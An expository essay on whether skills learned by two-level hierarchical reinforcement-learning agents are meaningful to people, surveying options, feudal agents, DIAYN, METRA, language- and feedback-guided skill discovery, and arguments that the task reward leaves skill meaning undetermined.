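# Whether skills learned jointly in hierarchical agents mean anything to people, and what follows for interpretability

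## How a two-level agent works and what it means for a skill to have a meaning

A hierarchical agent is an AI system that makes decisions at two levels. A high-level policy chooses a skill, which is a way of behaving that usually lasts several steps, and a low-level policy turns that skill into actions such as wheel speeds or button presses. Researchers have built such agents since at least the early 1990s, mostly because long tasks are easier to learn in pieces. Some also hope that the pieces will make the agent easier to understand. *Discovering Temporal Structure* (Klissarov, Bagaria and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a plan to "reach the stairs" and then "descend to the first floor". A person can follow and correct a plan like that, but learns little from a list of the forces at a robot's joints. The skills only help in this way if they mean something to people, which depends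 a good deal on how the agent learned them.

A household robot has to fetch a cup from the kitchen and bring it to the sofa in the living room. It sets its motors ten times a second. At the start, the high-level policy receives the camera image and chooses the skill "go to the doorway". At every step, the low-level policy then uses the current image and the chosen skill to set the wheel speeds. After 80 steps the robot reaches the doorway, a termination rule ends the skill, and the high-level policy chooses "go to the table". It then chooses "grasp the cup", "go to the doorway" again, "go to the sofa" and "release the cup". The episode takes 320 steps at the lower level and six choices at the upper one. Some agents have more levels. *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (Pateria, Subagdja and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of planning a trip to Hawaii with three levels. The top policy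 chooses "book tickets", the policy for booking tickets chooses "open booking website", and only the policies at the bottom carry out basic actions.

The names in quotation marks are for the reader's convenience. Inside the robot, the high-level policy passes down a skill code, which can be just a number. If the code is 3, someone still has to check whether "go to the doorway" accurately describes what the robot does under that code.

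Agents like this one learn by reinforcement learning, which is trial and error with a numerical score. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2026) repeats the standard description, in which the agent at each step observes a state, chooses an action, arrives in a new state and receives a reward. A policy is the rule that leads from states to actions. Training changes the policy to raise the expected return, r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …, where each r is the reward at one step and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. Suppose the robot receives 1 when the cup reaches the sofa and 0 at every other step, and that γ is 0.995. At the outset, delivery at step 320 is then worth about 0.20 and delivery at step 420 about 0.12, so training favours the quicker route. The policy is usually a neural network. A flat agent has one such network and no separate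 skill level, so there is nothing a person can read between the camera image and the wheel speeds.

### Options, subgoals and skill codes

The standard formal version of a skill is the option, which Sutton, Precup and Singh (1999), in *Between MDPs and semi-MDPs*, defined by three parts:

- a start set I, the states in which the agent may begin the option;
- a policy π, which gives the probability of each action in each state while the option runs;
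- a termination rule β, which gives, for each state, the probability that the option stops there.

Their example is an option for opening a door. Its start set contains the states in which a door is present, its policy has the agent reach for the knob, grasp it and turn it, and its termination rule ends the option when the door is open. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Option Shielding* (2026) still uses the same three parts.

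In state s, the high-level policy picks one of the options whose start set contains s. The option's policy draws an action and the environment moves to a new state s′, where the option either stops, with probability β(s′), or draws another action. When it stops, the high-level policy picks again. If β is the same everywhere, the option lasts 1/β steps on average, so a value of 0.05 gives 20 steps. An ordinary action is the special case in which β is 1 in every state. As the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) puts it, "An option is not just a label", and naming an option doesn't determine its start set, its policy or its stopping probabilities.

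Sutton and his co-authors note in a footnote that the options for picking up an object and for putting it down may prescribe different actions in the same intermediate state. This explains much of the interest in reading skills. When a robot's gripper surrounds a cup on the table, an observer can't tell from the scene alone whether the fingers will close or open, but can tell if they also know which option is running and what it does.

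Many agents use a subgoal in place of a list of options. The high-level policy specifies a state for the robot to reach, and a single low-level policy learns to reach whatever state it is given. Researchers call this arrangement feudal, with a manager above and a worker below. In HIRO, an algorithm that Klissarov and colleagues describe, the subgoal g is a desired change of state. The low-level policy receives a reward of −‖s + g − s′‖ for moving from s to s′, which is highest when the robot makes exactly the desired change. A person can read such a subgoal if it is in familiar units, for example half a metre to the east. FeUdal Networks, another feudal design, learns its space of subgoals during training, and a direction in that space has no familiar units.

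The same difficulty arises with continuous skill codes, where the high-level policy passes a vector of numbers to the low-level policy. In *Hierarchical Latent Action Model* (2026), the high-level policy predicts a skill vector from the current image and a task description, and the low-level policy acts on the image and the vector. Rho, Trinh and colleagues (2025), in *Reference Grounded Skill Discovery*, use vectors of length one, so that each direction stands for a way of moving a simulated human body. Nearby vectors should give similar movements, which lets an agent blend skills, as it could not with a numbered list. A skill code can also be a sentence.

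### Four training regimes

In the oldest arrangement, people define the skills by hand. Sutton and his co-authors tested options in a grid maze of four rooms. They wrote eight options, two for each room, which take the agent from anywhere in the room to one of its two exits. Each option had a termination probability of 0 inside the room and 1 outside it. The agent only had to work out which option to choose. With single-cell moves, correct estimates of the return spread outward from the goal by one cell per round of planning, but with the exit options they covered the whole maze after two rounds. When the goal was in the middle of a room, the agent also needed single-cell moves, because the exit options alone could never reach it. People know what these skills mean because the designers specified it before training began.

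A developer can also train the skills first, then freeze them while the high-level policy learns to use them. Pateria and colleagues call the first stage independent subtask discovery. It usually happens before the agent has a particular task, so something other than the task reward must shape the skills. *Hierarchical Latent Action Model* instead trains both levels on videos, then freezes the high-level policy and adjusts the low-level one to a particular robot.

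Both levels can instead learn at the same time, with a separate reward for each skill. In an example from Klissarov and colleagues, a robot's grasping skill earns a reward when the gripper holds the object, while the high-level policy learns when grasping helps with the task. *Interpretable Meta-Policies for Neural Decision Making* (Emunds, Blüml and colleagues, 2026) trains game-playing agents this way, including on Seaquest, an Atari game in which a submarine has to shoot enemies and surface for oxygen. A large language model writes a reward function for each skill using the game's manual. Each skill learns from its own reward, and the high-level policy learns from the game's score. All of them use the same recorded play, so a skill can improve even while another one controls the agent. Feudal agents mostly fit this pattern too, because the worker is rewarded for reaching subgoals.

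The remaining regime trains both levels together on the task reward alone. The option-critic is its best-known algorithm. Emunds and colleagues include an agent of this type for comparison, with a neural high-level policy and no rewards for individual skills. Training adjusts the choice among skills and the behaviour within each skill only to raise the score, and in the option-critic it adjusts when each skill stops for the same purpose. In the other regimes, a person or a second training signal also influences what each skill becomes. The problem of meaning concerns this unconstrained form of joint training. The fetching robot receives a reward of 1 for delivering the cup whether code 3 ends at the doorway, ends halfway to the table, or does one thing in the morning and another at night, as long as the cup arrives equally soon.

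### What makes a skill meaningful

A skill is meaningful if it has a short description from which a person can predict what the agent will do and when it will stop, including in new situations. This definition follows the notion of "simulatability", a person's ability to work out the agent's actions from the states it is in. Researchers agree on this notion, but there is no agreed measure of how interpretable a policy is, as Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues (2025) point out in *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs*.

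Recent experiments with people put this into practice. *ReShap* (2026) shows participants situations from Atari games along with a readable version of the agent's policy, and asks which action the agent would take. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026) measures the share of 20 test cases in which a participant correctly predicts an AI system's decision from an explanation. The experimenters hide the decision so that participants can't copy it. *ReShap* also asks participants to rate their trust in the agent on a five-point scale, but this doesn't measure whether they can predict its actions, since a person may well trust an agent whose next move they couldn't guess.

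Both studies concern single decisions. A skill lasts for many steps, so a test of its meaning must also cover how it ends. One could give a person the description "it drives to the nearest doorway and stops there" and the plan of a flat the robot has never been in, with a chair in the way. The person would then draw the robot's path and mark where the skill ends, without having to predict the wheel speeds. If the drawings match the robot's behaviour well, and match it worse when people receive the description of a different skill, then the original description tells people what the skill does.

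The description has to be short because a printout of the network's weights also determines the robot's behaviour completely, yet no one can use it. Kohler and colleagues distinguish the effort of reproducing the computation behind one action from the effort of reading the whole policy. They cite the argument that a very deep decision tree can be harder to read than a compact neural network, even though decision trees are known for being clear. The description also has to work in new situations, since anyone can watch ten episodes and find a phrase that fits all ten. Meaning in this sense comes in degrees and depends on the reader. Given the same description, an engineer may predict the robot's behaviour well while the robot's owner has to guess.

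Three other properties are easier to measure, and none of them is enough.

A skill is useful if it helps the agent earn more reward or learn faster. Saulières notes that hierarchical reinforcement learning was originally meant to improve performance and generalisation, yet classifies hierarchical policies among those that are understandable by their form. Only 12 of the 20 works in that group concern interpretability, and several of those 12 attach human-readable labels or descriptions to the skills. A hierarchical structure is therefore not enough to make a policy understandable. The robot might benefit greatly from a skill that combines the end of one movement with the start of the next and is tuned to the furniture of a single flat, but no short sentence would describe that skill. "Turn round three times and stop" has a clear meaning but doesn't help the robot fetch cups.

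Skills are distinguishable if an observer can tell from the agent's behaviour which one is running. Some methods train for this. DIAYN, on which Rho and colleagues build, trains a second network, the discriminator, to predict the skill code z from the state s. The agent's reward is log q(z|s) − log p(z), where q is the probability the discriminator gives to the right code and p is the probability of drawing that code. With ten equally likely codes, the reward peaks at log 10, about 2.3, when the discriminator gives the right code a probability of 1. Ten skills that leave the robot in ten different rooms can reach that peak, but so can ten skills that leave it at ten spots a centimetre apart, if the discriminator can distinguish the spots.

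Making skills more different from one another does not solve the problem. Rho and colleagues also ran METRA, a method that seeks the greatest possible differences between skills, on a simulated human body with 69 action dimensions. The joints moved at random, without coordination between the arms, legs, torso and head. Rho and colleagues used the comparison to motivate their own method, and they acknowledge that earlier methods found structured skills on simpler bodies, such as four-legged robots. But the criticism is common, and *Language Guided Skill Discovery* (2024) makes it about robot arms, whose unstructured movements a discriminator can treat as highly diverse. *Leveraging Human Feedback for Semantically-Relevant Skill Discovery* (2026) finds a similar fault even in methods that learn from human preferences, which may discover only different ways of running forward.

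A skill is consistently used if the high-level policy calls it in the same circumstances, or in the same order, every time. *Offline Discovery of Interpretable Skills from Multi-Task Trajectories* (2026) relies on this property. It cuts recordings of behaviour into skills and finds sequences regular enough to serve as a fixed high-level program. A person can learn from this regularity that code 5 follows code 3 without knowing what the robot will do under either. For example, the robot might call code 3 whenever it sees the cup, but the path it then takes could vary with its starting point in ways that no brief description captures.

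### Four views

Researchers disagree about whether skills become meaningful when both levels learn from the task reward alone. Klissarov and colleagues write that in the option-critic line of work, interpretability "naturally emerges" from learning on the environment's reward.

On the opposing view, the reward does not determine what skills mean, and a skill that people can understand is only one of many outcomes that score equally well. Pateria and colleagues describe agents that end up switching between skills, called options, at almost every step, so that no option specialises in any recognisable behaviour.

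Others think designers must build meaning into the skills by giving each skill its own reward, as Emunds and colleagues do, or by using human labels or recorded movements.

The last view is that an agent can be left to learn any skills, because people can work out afterwards what the skills mean from the agent's behaviour or the activity inside its networks.

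## The view that learned skills come out meaningful

People who expect meaningful skills to emerge from training argue mainly from the structure of tasks. Suppose the fetching robot works in a building with ten rooms along one hallway. It can cover all 90 routes from one room to another with eleven skills, one for leaving a room and one for entering each of the ten. A robot with only a dozen skill codes does best if many errands can share each skill. Skills that begin and end at doorways can be shared this way, while a skill that stops halfway to a particular table helps with very few errands. A person would also divide the route at the doorways.

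An agent's body also limits its choice of skills. A four-legged robot can walk, turn or jump, but most other joint movements don't take it anywhere. This may be why published skills so often look like walking, turning or heading for a door, and why researchers have found subgoals even inside a frozen sequence model, as a later section describes. Florensa, Duan and Abbeel (2017) proposed a rival method in *Stochastic Neural Networks for Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning*, but still wrote that the option-critic can learn interpretable skills. They doubted only whether an agent could reuse those skills across complex tasks.

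### Two systems from 2017

Vezhnevets, Osindero and colleagues (2017), in *FeUdal Networks for Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning*, gave a game-playing agent a manager and a worker. The manager turns the screen into a state vector s and outputs a direction g in the space of such vectors. The worker earns the game's reward plus a bonus for moving in that direction. The manager's goal changes according to

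A · ∇cos(sₜ₊₁₀ − sₜ, gₜ),

where cos is the cosine similarity, which equals 1 when two directions coincide, and A is the amount by which the return beat the manager's forecast. If the agent moves a certain way for ten steps and then does better than expected, the manager shifts its goal towards that direction.

The team decided against training the whole network in one piece, with the worker's learning signal flowing back into the manager, because the goals would then lose "any semantic meaning" and become mere internal variables. So one of the best-known examples of emergent meaning comes from researchers who did not expect fully joint training to produce it. By meaning, they meant only that a goal stands for an advantageous direction in the network's own learned space.

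Vezhnevets and colleagues' evidence that people can make sense of the goals comes from Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game in which rewards are rare. For each moment in the game's first room, they searched for the later moment that best matched the manager's goal. A few later moments matched repeatedly, which they described as "interpretably useful waypoints". In the submarine game Seaquest, they fed the worker one random goal at a time and mapped where the submarine went. The maps show that the worker responds to its goals. The waypoints are weaker evidence, because the search finds them only after the episode ends, and someone who saw the goal vector beforehand could not have said where the agent was heading.

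Florensa and colleagues trained the skills first, on a simulated swimming robot rewarded for speed in any direction. The robot drew a skill code at the start of each run and kept it throughout. To make the codes differ, the researchers divided the floor into cells and added a bonus proportional to log p̂(z|c), where p̂(z|c) is the share of visits to cell c that the robot made under code z. If the robot made 30 of its 40 visits to a cell under code 2 and the other 10 under code 5, the logarithm is −0.29 for code 2 and −1.39 for code 5. Under code 5, the robot can therefore earn a larger bonus elsewhere, so the codes spread out over the floor.

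Appending the code to the robot's observations rarely gave each code its own behaviour. When the networks multiplied the two together instead, 80% of them learned at least a forward and a backward skill, and a larger bonus raised this to 100%. The researchers then froze the skills and trained a high-level policy to choose among them in mazes.

They concluded that "each latent code generates a particular, interpretable behavior" from plots of the robot's position over 100 runs. Those plots show the same two coordinates that the bonus used to push the codes apart, so they would probably show some separation whatever the body was doing. Still, six policies trained separately, without the bonus, each learned its own way of moving, mostly forwards or backwards, which supports the idea that a body has natural skills. But in the mazes, the robot sometimes turned by using a forward skill against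 a wall, which someone who knew the skill as "swims forward" might not have predicted.

In both papers the researchers judged the skills themselves, from pictures of their own design.

### Rewarding skills for being distinguishable

Eysenbach, Gupta and colleagues (2018), in *Diversity Is All You Need*, removed the speed reward and kept only the pressure on skills to differ. Their method, DIAYN, starts from the mutual information between the state S and the skill code Z, which measures how much an observer learns about the code by seeing the state:

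I(S;Z) = H[Z] − H[Z|S].

H[Z] is the entropy, or uncertainty, of the code, and H[Z|S] is the uncertainty that remains once the observer has seen the state. With ten equally likely codes, H[Z] is log 10, about 2.30. If the observer can always identify the code from the state, H[Z|S] is 0 and the mutual information is 2.30. If the state provides no information about the code, the mutual information is 0.

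The researchers also wanted the agent to act as randomly as possible, so they added H[A|S], the entropy of its actions A in a given state. Finally, they wanted skills to differ in ways that an onlooker can see. Nobody can tell how hard a robot arm grips a cup if the cup doesn't move. They therefore subtracted I(A;Z|S), the information that actions carry about the code beyond what the state already reveals. This equals H[A|S] − H[A|S,Z], so H[A|S] cancels and the full objective becomes

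F = H[Z] − H[Z|S] + H[A|S,Z].

The first term is largest when all codes are equally likely, and the researchers fix it at that maximum. The second rewards reaching states that make the code easy to guess, and the third rewards each skill for acting randomly.

To calculate the second term, one would need p(z|s), the true probability of each code in each state, which is out of reach when there are very many states. DIAYN replaces it with the discriminator's estimate, q(z|s). A wrong estimate can only lower the average of log q(z|s), so

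I(S;Z) ≥ E[log q(z|s) − log p(z)],

where E is the average over codes and the states they lead to. The quantity in the brackets is DIAYN's reward, which the previous section introduced. By raising it, training pushes up a lower bound on the mutual information.

Suppose the agent draws code 3 out of ten and keeps it for an episode. At first the discriminator gives every code a probability of 0.1 in every state, so the reward is log 0.1 − log 0.1 = 0. By chance, code 3 leads to the left side of the room slightly more often than the other codes do. The discriminator learns this and gives code 3 a probability of 0.2 there, which raises the reward to log 2, or 0.69. Training then makes code 3 lead to the left more often, and the discriminator raises its probability further. When it reaches 0.5, the reward is 1.61, while any other code that leads to the same area earns about −0.59. The two networks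 reinforce each other in this way until each code leads to its own set of states.

The most encouraging early results for the view that learned skills come out meaningful are from Eysenbach and colleagues, who trained simulated agents with no task reward. A two-legged "cheetah" learned to run forwards and backwards at various speeds, to flip and to fall over. A one-legged hopper learned to balance, hop and dive. A four-legged "ant" learned to jump and to walk along many curves, though none of its skills took it in a straight line. They report that the skills hardly changed when training began from a different random starting point.

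It does not come from joint training, however; DIAYN draws its codes at random. Eysenbach and colleagues chose this because a high-level policy that learns alongside the skills stops choosing the bad ones, which then receive no signal to improve. An earlier method that learned how often to draw each code soon settled on a handful of skills.

### From distinct to meaningful

Eysenbach and colleagues acknowledge that distinguishable skills need not differ in any meaningful way, and they address this by having the skills act randomly. If each skill makes the robot wander by 30 centimetres, the ten skills from the previous section that end a centimetre apart become impossible to distinguish. They can then earn the full reward only by moving further from one another.

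This spreads the skills out but doesn't determine what each one should be. Eysenbach and colleagues prove that in a grid world the best solution divides the cells evenly among the skills. With four skills in an open square of 16 cells, the discriminator's reward reaches its maximum of log 4, about 1.39, whether the skills divide the square by quadrant, by row or by column. In an apartment, some divisions would follow the rooms and others would cut across them. A body with many joints allows far more divisions, such as one by the angle of the left elbow.

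*Language Guided Skill Discovery* tested several methods on a simulated robot arm that started as far as possible from an object on a table. DIAYN and another method based on mutual information never learned to move the object. The paper attributes this to the discriminator's ability to tell skills apart by tiny numerical differences, which lets the arm earn the full reward through small changes in its own posture.

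*METRA* (2023) replaces the discriminator with a distance. A network φ assigns each state a point in space, and neighbouring states, one time step apart, may lie at most 1 apart. For a skill code z, the reward at each step is (φ(s′) − φ(s))·z. Over an episode the intermediate points cancel, which leaves

(φ(s_T) − φ(s₀))·z,

where s₀ is the first state and s_T the last. A skill thus earns most by taking the agent as many steps as possible from its starting state, in the direction z. Skills that end a centimetre apart earn almost nothing extra for the difference. In a comparison with ten earlier methods, METRA alone learned to move a four-legged robot and a humanoid about when the agent saw only camera images. With numbered codes it also learned a backflip and a static pose. An earlier method, LSD, had measured plain distance between states, which works for coordinates but means little for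 the pixels of an image.

On the humanoid with 69 action dimensions, the same method produced the uncoordinated jerking described in the previous section. Rho and colleagues attribute this to the size of the search space, which grows exponentially with the number of joints while the share of meaningful movements stays small. They also found that METRA's reward works poorly for repetitive movements. If the robot observes only its own posture, a full stride returns it to the posture it started in, so φ(s_T) equals φ(s₀) and walking gets no reward. Adding the robot's position in the room does not help much, because the skills then mostly capture position rather than movement.

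Rho and colleagues' own method, Reference Grounded Skill Discovery, structures the space of codes before the robot moves. They trained an encoder on 20 motion-capture recordings of people walking, running, sidestepping, moving backwards and punching. The encoder learned to map postures from the same recording to the same direction and postures from different recordings to different directions, and was then frozen. With this encoder as the discriminator, DIAYN's reward becomes a constant plus a multiple of μ(s)·z, where μ(s) is the encoder's direction for the current posture. If z is the direction of the sidestepping recording, the robot gets the most reward by sidestepping. Directions close to z produce variations on the sidestep. From a single recorded sidestep to the right, the robot learned to sidestep while turning by different amounts, and from a punch at one fixed target it learned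 to punch at many targets.

They then froze the skills and trained a high-level policy to reach a goal while moving backwards. When the goal was in front of it, the robot made a wide detour to keep moving backwards. A robot trained by a rival imitation method switched to walking forwards, and another ended up ignoring the instruction and running. Someone who knew only that the first robot "moves backwards" could have predicted the detour. This is close to what a meaningful skill requires, but people had chosen the recordings, and the high-level policy earned extra reward for keeping to the commanded style.

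### Adding a judge

*Language Guided Skill Discovery* still rewards diverse skills, but uses GPT-4 Turbo to determine which differences count. A fixed program turns the robot's state into a sentence, and GPT-4 Turbo describes that state as instructed by a prompt. A second network turns each description into a vector, and the distance between two states is 1 minus the cosine similarity of their vectors. The method then trains the skills as METRA does, but uses this distance to limit how far φ may move at each step, so a change that leaves the description the same earns no reward.

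For the robot arm, the prompt specified the distance between arm and object until the object moved, and after that the distance the object had travelled. The researchers sampled 200 skills, which moved the object half a metre on average, five times as far as those of the next best method. This is a large improvement, but they had decided in advance that the skills should move the object. They measured distance and coverage, and did not test whether people could name or predict the skills.

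*Human-Aligned Skill Discovery* (Hussonnois, Karimpanal and Rana, 2025) uses human preferences to guide skill learning. A person sees two stretches of behaviour and picks the better one, and a reward model learns to predict the choice. If the model scores one stretch a point higher than the other, it predicts that the person will prefer that stretch with probability e/(1 + e), or about 73%. The method then trains the skills on both this learned reward and a reward for diversity.

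In most of the experiments, a formula simulated human preferences, favouring paths that went far from the start and avoided dangerous areas. With the resulting skills, a high-level policy reached 98.5% of 1,000 goals in a flat two-dimensional room, with an average safety cost of 6.7. Skills trained without preferences reached 99.5%, with an average safety cost of 12.0. To check the method with real people, the researchers gave 1,400 preferences themselves in about an hour, trained a reward model on them and used it in place of a person during training. The results were similar, though noisier. Preferences can evidently make skills safer, but a person may prefer one path to another without being able to say what skill either belongs to.

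In *Leveraging Human Feedback for Semantically-Relevant Skill Discovery*, the same three researchers asked people to name behaviours instead. A labeller gives each short stretch of behaviour a category, such as "running", or marks it as irrelevant. From the start, part of each skill code specifies a category, and the skill gets more reward when a network trained on the labels assigns its behaviour to that category.

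The main experiments used 1,400 labels, again simulated. For four simulated bodies, the categories were the benchmark's own tasks, and the researchers used a formula to draw each label according to the reward the behaviour would have earned on those tasks. When they sampled behaviour at random for labelling, only 15% of the samples from the four-legged robot and 2% from the hopper fell into a relevant category. Some samples came from early in training, and a person might well have had names for some of the behaviours outside the categories. Even so, the figures suggest that training for diversity alone seldom produced the behaviours the designers had in mind.

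The authors also supplied 400 labels, in about 20 minutes, for a two-dimensional navigation task with four target areas. The resulting skills looked much like those learned from simulated labels, but the human and simulated labels disagreed 30% of the time. One reason was that people accepted paths ending just outside a target area, which the formula rejected. Disagreement this large on such a simple task makes it hard to say how well simulated labels can replace human ones for less clear-cut categories, such as walking and running.

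### Self-play with both levels learning

*Game-Guided Skill Discovery Through Self-Play for Playable Agent Control* (Rho, Kim and colleagues, 2026) provides the newest evidence and the closest to the joint training at issue. Simulated robots competed against earlier versions of themselves. Four-legged robots wrestled and fenced, robot arms played air hockey, and humanoids boxed. Every ten steps, a high-level policy chooses one of five or six skills. It observes the whole game, while the low-level policy observes only the robot's own body, so a skill cannot depend directly on what the opponent does.

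Both levels learn at the same time, which the researchers argue helps because better strategies lead to situations that call for new skills, and new skills make better strategies possible. Both policies receive the game's reward. The high-level policy also gets a bonus for using a variety of skills, and the low-level policy also gets log q(z|s), DIAYN's reward for making skills distinguishable. The wrestling robots learned to turn, walk and push, and the boxers learned to walk, punch and raise their guard. Different training runs produced different sets of skills, but moving about and striking kept appearing, which fits the argument from natural parts.

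To score the skills, the researchers filmed each one for five seconds, used a Gemini model to describe the film in a sentence, and averaged the distances between the descriptions. If the output was "no semantic meaning", every pair that included that skill counted as zero. The score was about twice that of the best earlier method on the four-legged robot and the humanoid, and 28% higher on the arm. But for the arm, the researchers prompted the model to name the region of the table that the arm moved over, so a high score means only that the skills covered different regions.

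Five people, two of them authors, then took over from the high-level policy, using one key for each skill. After reading brief tips and practising for at most five minutes, they steered the robots through mazes and pushed a cube. They succeeded in at least 84% of the 25 attempts at each task, although the training games had no walls or cubes. This is better evidence than a caption, because a player has to anticipate what a key will do. But the players could also watch the robot and correct their mistakes, and they did not try skills from another method for comparison.

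The effect of a skill also depended on context. When a boxer switched from skill 5 to skill 2 it leaned back, and when it switched from 2 to 5 it threw a hard forward punch, which a player who had learned each key separately would not have expected. In air hockey, each skill on its own moved the arm to one part of the table and held it there, and the shots came from switching between skills. Rho, Kim and colleagues suggest that a skill can stay predictable within a few kinds of situation, but warn that too many kinds would make the controls hard to understand.

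The researchers no longer claim that distinctness makes the skills meaningful. In their account, the game determines which behaviours are worth learning, and the discriminator assigns them to codes. They stress that nobody specified the skills, and unlike some designers, they did not write a separate reward for each named skill. But the boxing reward is based on damage from punches, facing the opponent and closing the distance, so the training already included people's idea of boxing.

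This work has shown that learned skills can be easy to recognise, on simple bodies with little guidance and on complex ones when recordings, prompts or games narrow the choice. Extending the finding to unconstrained joint training means assuming that the task reward alone would make skills as recognisable. None of these systems had both levels trained on that reward alone, and the boxers' skills might have looked quite different without the reward for distinctness. It also means assuming that a name that fits a film of a skill will predict what the skill does in other situations. The researchers identified the skills using their own judgement, a formula or a language model, and the few outsiders who played with the skills never had to write down a prediction before pressing a key.

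## The view that reward leaves the meaning of skills open

The task reward depends only on which states the agent visits and which actions it takes. The skill code stays inside the agent. If the high-level policy μ picks a code z at every step and the low-level policy π acts on it, the agent takes action a in state s with probability

P(a|s) = Σ μ(z|s) · π(a|s,z),

where the sum runs over all the codes. Two agents with the same P behave alike and earn the same return on average, even if they divide the work between their two levels quite differently.

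Many divisions give the same P. Suppose a robot turns left at a junction half the time and right the other half. It may have one skill that always turns left and another that always turns right, and choose each half the time. Or it may have two skills that each turn left half the time, so knowing the skill does not help an observer predict the next turn. If the networks are flexible enough to represent both agents, the task reward does not favor the readable one. The same holds when a code lasts for several steps, except that the sum then runs over sequences of codes and stopping points.

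An agent can achieve the best possible return without skills. Harb, Bacon and colleagues (2017) point out in *When Waiting is not an Option* that single actions are enough, which makes it hard to define a good set of options. Liu and Jing's *When Do Options Help?* (2026) reports option-critic experiments in which agents still gained from having more options when forced to choose a new one at every step.

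### Names, groupings and boundaries

Swapping the names of two skills is harmless. For example, swapping codes 3 and 5 in both levels of the fetching robot doesn't change its behaviour, and a person only has to swap the two labels.

Grouping the behaviour differently makes the codes even harder to interpret. In the kitchen, code 3 might mean "go to the doorway" and code 5 "grasp the cup", while in the living room code 3 means "release the cup" and code 5 "go to the doorway". The robot still delivers the cup, but neither code has a single meaning. *On the Identifiability of Latent Action Policies* (Lachapelle, 2025) gives a simpler example, in which code 1 means "left" in one state and "right" in another.

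The boundaries between skills can also move. Code 3 might end a metre short of the doorway, so that the robot covers the last metre under the next skill before heading for the table. If the stopping point depends on where the robot started, a person won't be able to work out from a short description when the skill ends.

### Ten states and two rooms

Suppose the robot's route consists of ten states, five in the kitchen and five in the living room, with one correct action in each. The high-level policy chooses between two skills, A and B, at every state, so there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 ways to assign skills to states. Under any of them, the low-level policy can learn the correct action for each state with its assigned skill, so all 1,024 can earn the same return.

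Only two assignments match the rooms: A in the kitchen and B in the living room, or the reverse. These differ only in the skills' names. A few others may also make sense to a person, for example if the floor changes from tiles to carpet after the third state. But 504 assignments switch skills four or five times along the route, and few of those can be described much more briefly than by listing the states.

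The reward also leaves open what skill A would do in the living room if the robot never calls it there. It might cross the room or drive into a wall. So even when the assignment of skills matches the rooms, a person who has learned that A "crosses the kitchen" can't tell from this what it would do elsewhere.

Two limits on switching each remove about 98% of the possible assignments, but only two of those left under each limit match the rooms. If the robot may switch at most once, 20 assignments remain. Two of them never switch, and the other 18 switch at one of the nine places between neighbouring states, with either skill first. If each skill must instead run for at least three states at a time, 18 assignments remain.

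Harb and colleagues make switching expensive instead of forbidding it. Each switch costs the agent an amount η. If an option continues with probability κ at each step, its average cost per step is

(1 − γκ)η.

With γ at 0.99, an option that always stops after one step incurs a penalty of η per step, while one that continues with probability 0.95 incurs about 0.06η. The penalty's proposers mainly wanted to help agents with limited computing time decide faster, though they also argue that longer options are easier to interpret. On the ten-state route, however, the agent minimises the penalty by never switching. Dividing the route by room adds to the penalty and earns no extra reward, so the penalty alone would favour collapse into one skill that does everything.

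The return can't determine the right penalty for switching options either. In *Opportunity-Cost Option-Critic*, Ammoura, Kayal and Daher (2026) showed that if the agent learned this penalty by maximising the return, the penalty would fall to zero, because it can only reduce the return. They therefore trained the penalty towards a separate target, the amount by which the current option's value exceeds that of the best alternative. This discourages the agent from abandoning an option that is clearly better. When the current option and the best alternative are equally good, the target is zero and the tie remains.

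Ties of this kind also occur when a model learns skills from recordings. In *Learning Options via Compression*, Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2022) collected 2,000 solutions to tasks in which an agent picks up three objects in a given order on a small grid. They trained models to cut the recordings into skills that reproduce the actions, then checked whether the cuts fell where the agent had just picked up an object. They scored the cuts with F1, which combines the share of the model's cuts that are correct with the share of correct cuts that the model finds. A perfect score is 1.

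Two standard methods scored 0.32. They made every action its own skill, which finds nearly all the correct boundaries but also many false ones. Requiring skills to last at least three steps raised the scores only to 0.35 and 0.36. One method's skills then moved the agent towards objects but stopped at seemingly random places, and the other's had no apparent structure. All the models had learned by imitation to reproduce the recordings. Imitation leaves the meaning of skills open, as the task reward does, because both depend only on the resulting behaviour.

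### Changing the code

The freedom is greater still when codes are vectors of numbers. Suppose the high-level policy passes down two numbers, which the low-level policy treats as metres to the east and metres to the north. Now take any invertible function f, that is, any change of code that can be undone. Let the high-level policy output f(z) instead of z, and let the low-level policy apply f⁻¹ before it acts:

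π′(a|s,f(z)) = π(a|s,z).

The two changes cancel, and the wheels turn exactly as before.

If f rotates the code by 45 degrees, "half a metre east" changes from (0.5, 0) to about (0.35, 0.35). A person could work this out from a few examples. But f may also scramble the codes so that neighbouring vectors send the robot to opposite ends of the flat. It may also differ from one flat to another, as long as the low-level policy can identify which version applies. A person who has learned the code in one flat would then have to start again in the next. HIRO avoids this by separately rewarding the low-level policy for making the requested change of state. When the codes are sentences, their words can similarly drift from their ordinary meanings, as a later section explains.

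There is a version of this argument for numbered codes too. Schur (2026), in *Identifying Latent Actions and Dynamics from Offline Data via Demonstrator Diversity*, studies videos of several demonstrators whose actions the learner can't see. For a given state, let the matrix T contain the effects of each hidden action, and let Π contain the probability that each demonstrator chooses it. The observed behaviour is their product, and for any invertible matrix S,

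TΠ = (TS)(S⁻¹Π).

S cancels out, so the videos can't distinguish T from TS, provided that the entries are still valid probabilities.

The junction shows how this applies to skills. Suppose one task calls for a left turn 60% of the time and a second calls for one 30% of the time. A robot with one skill for each direction can do this by choosing the left-turning skill 60% of the time in the first task and 30% in the second. A robot whose two skills turn left 80% and 20% of the time can do the same by choosing the 80% skill two-thirds of the time in the first task and one-sixth of the time in the second.

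### A related theorem about images

The best-known result of this kind concerns images rather than agents. In *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018) proved that a learner without labels can't, in general, find the separate factors behind a set of images, such as the position and size of an object, unless it makes further assumptions. For any two or more independent factors z, there are infinitely many invertible functions f such that f(z) has the same distribution as z, yet changing any one factor almost always changes every component of f(z).

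Imagine photographs of a cup in which its horizontal position x and its size y vary independently, each following the standard bell curve. Define two new factors,

u = (x + y)/√2 and v = (x − y)/√2.

The factors u and v are also independent and follow the same bell curve. Each photograph corresponds to exactly one pair (u, v), so a world built from u and v would produce the same photographs just as often. But making the cup larger without moving it changes both u and v. A learner that sees only the photographs can't tell which pair of factors is right. The theorem also covers factors that are evenly spread over a range.

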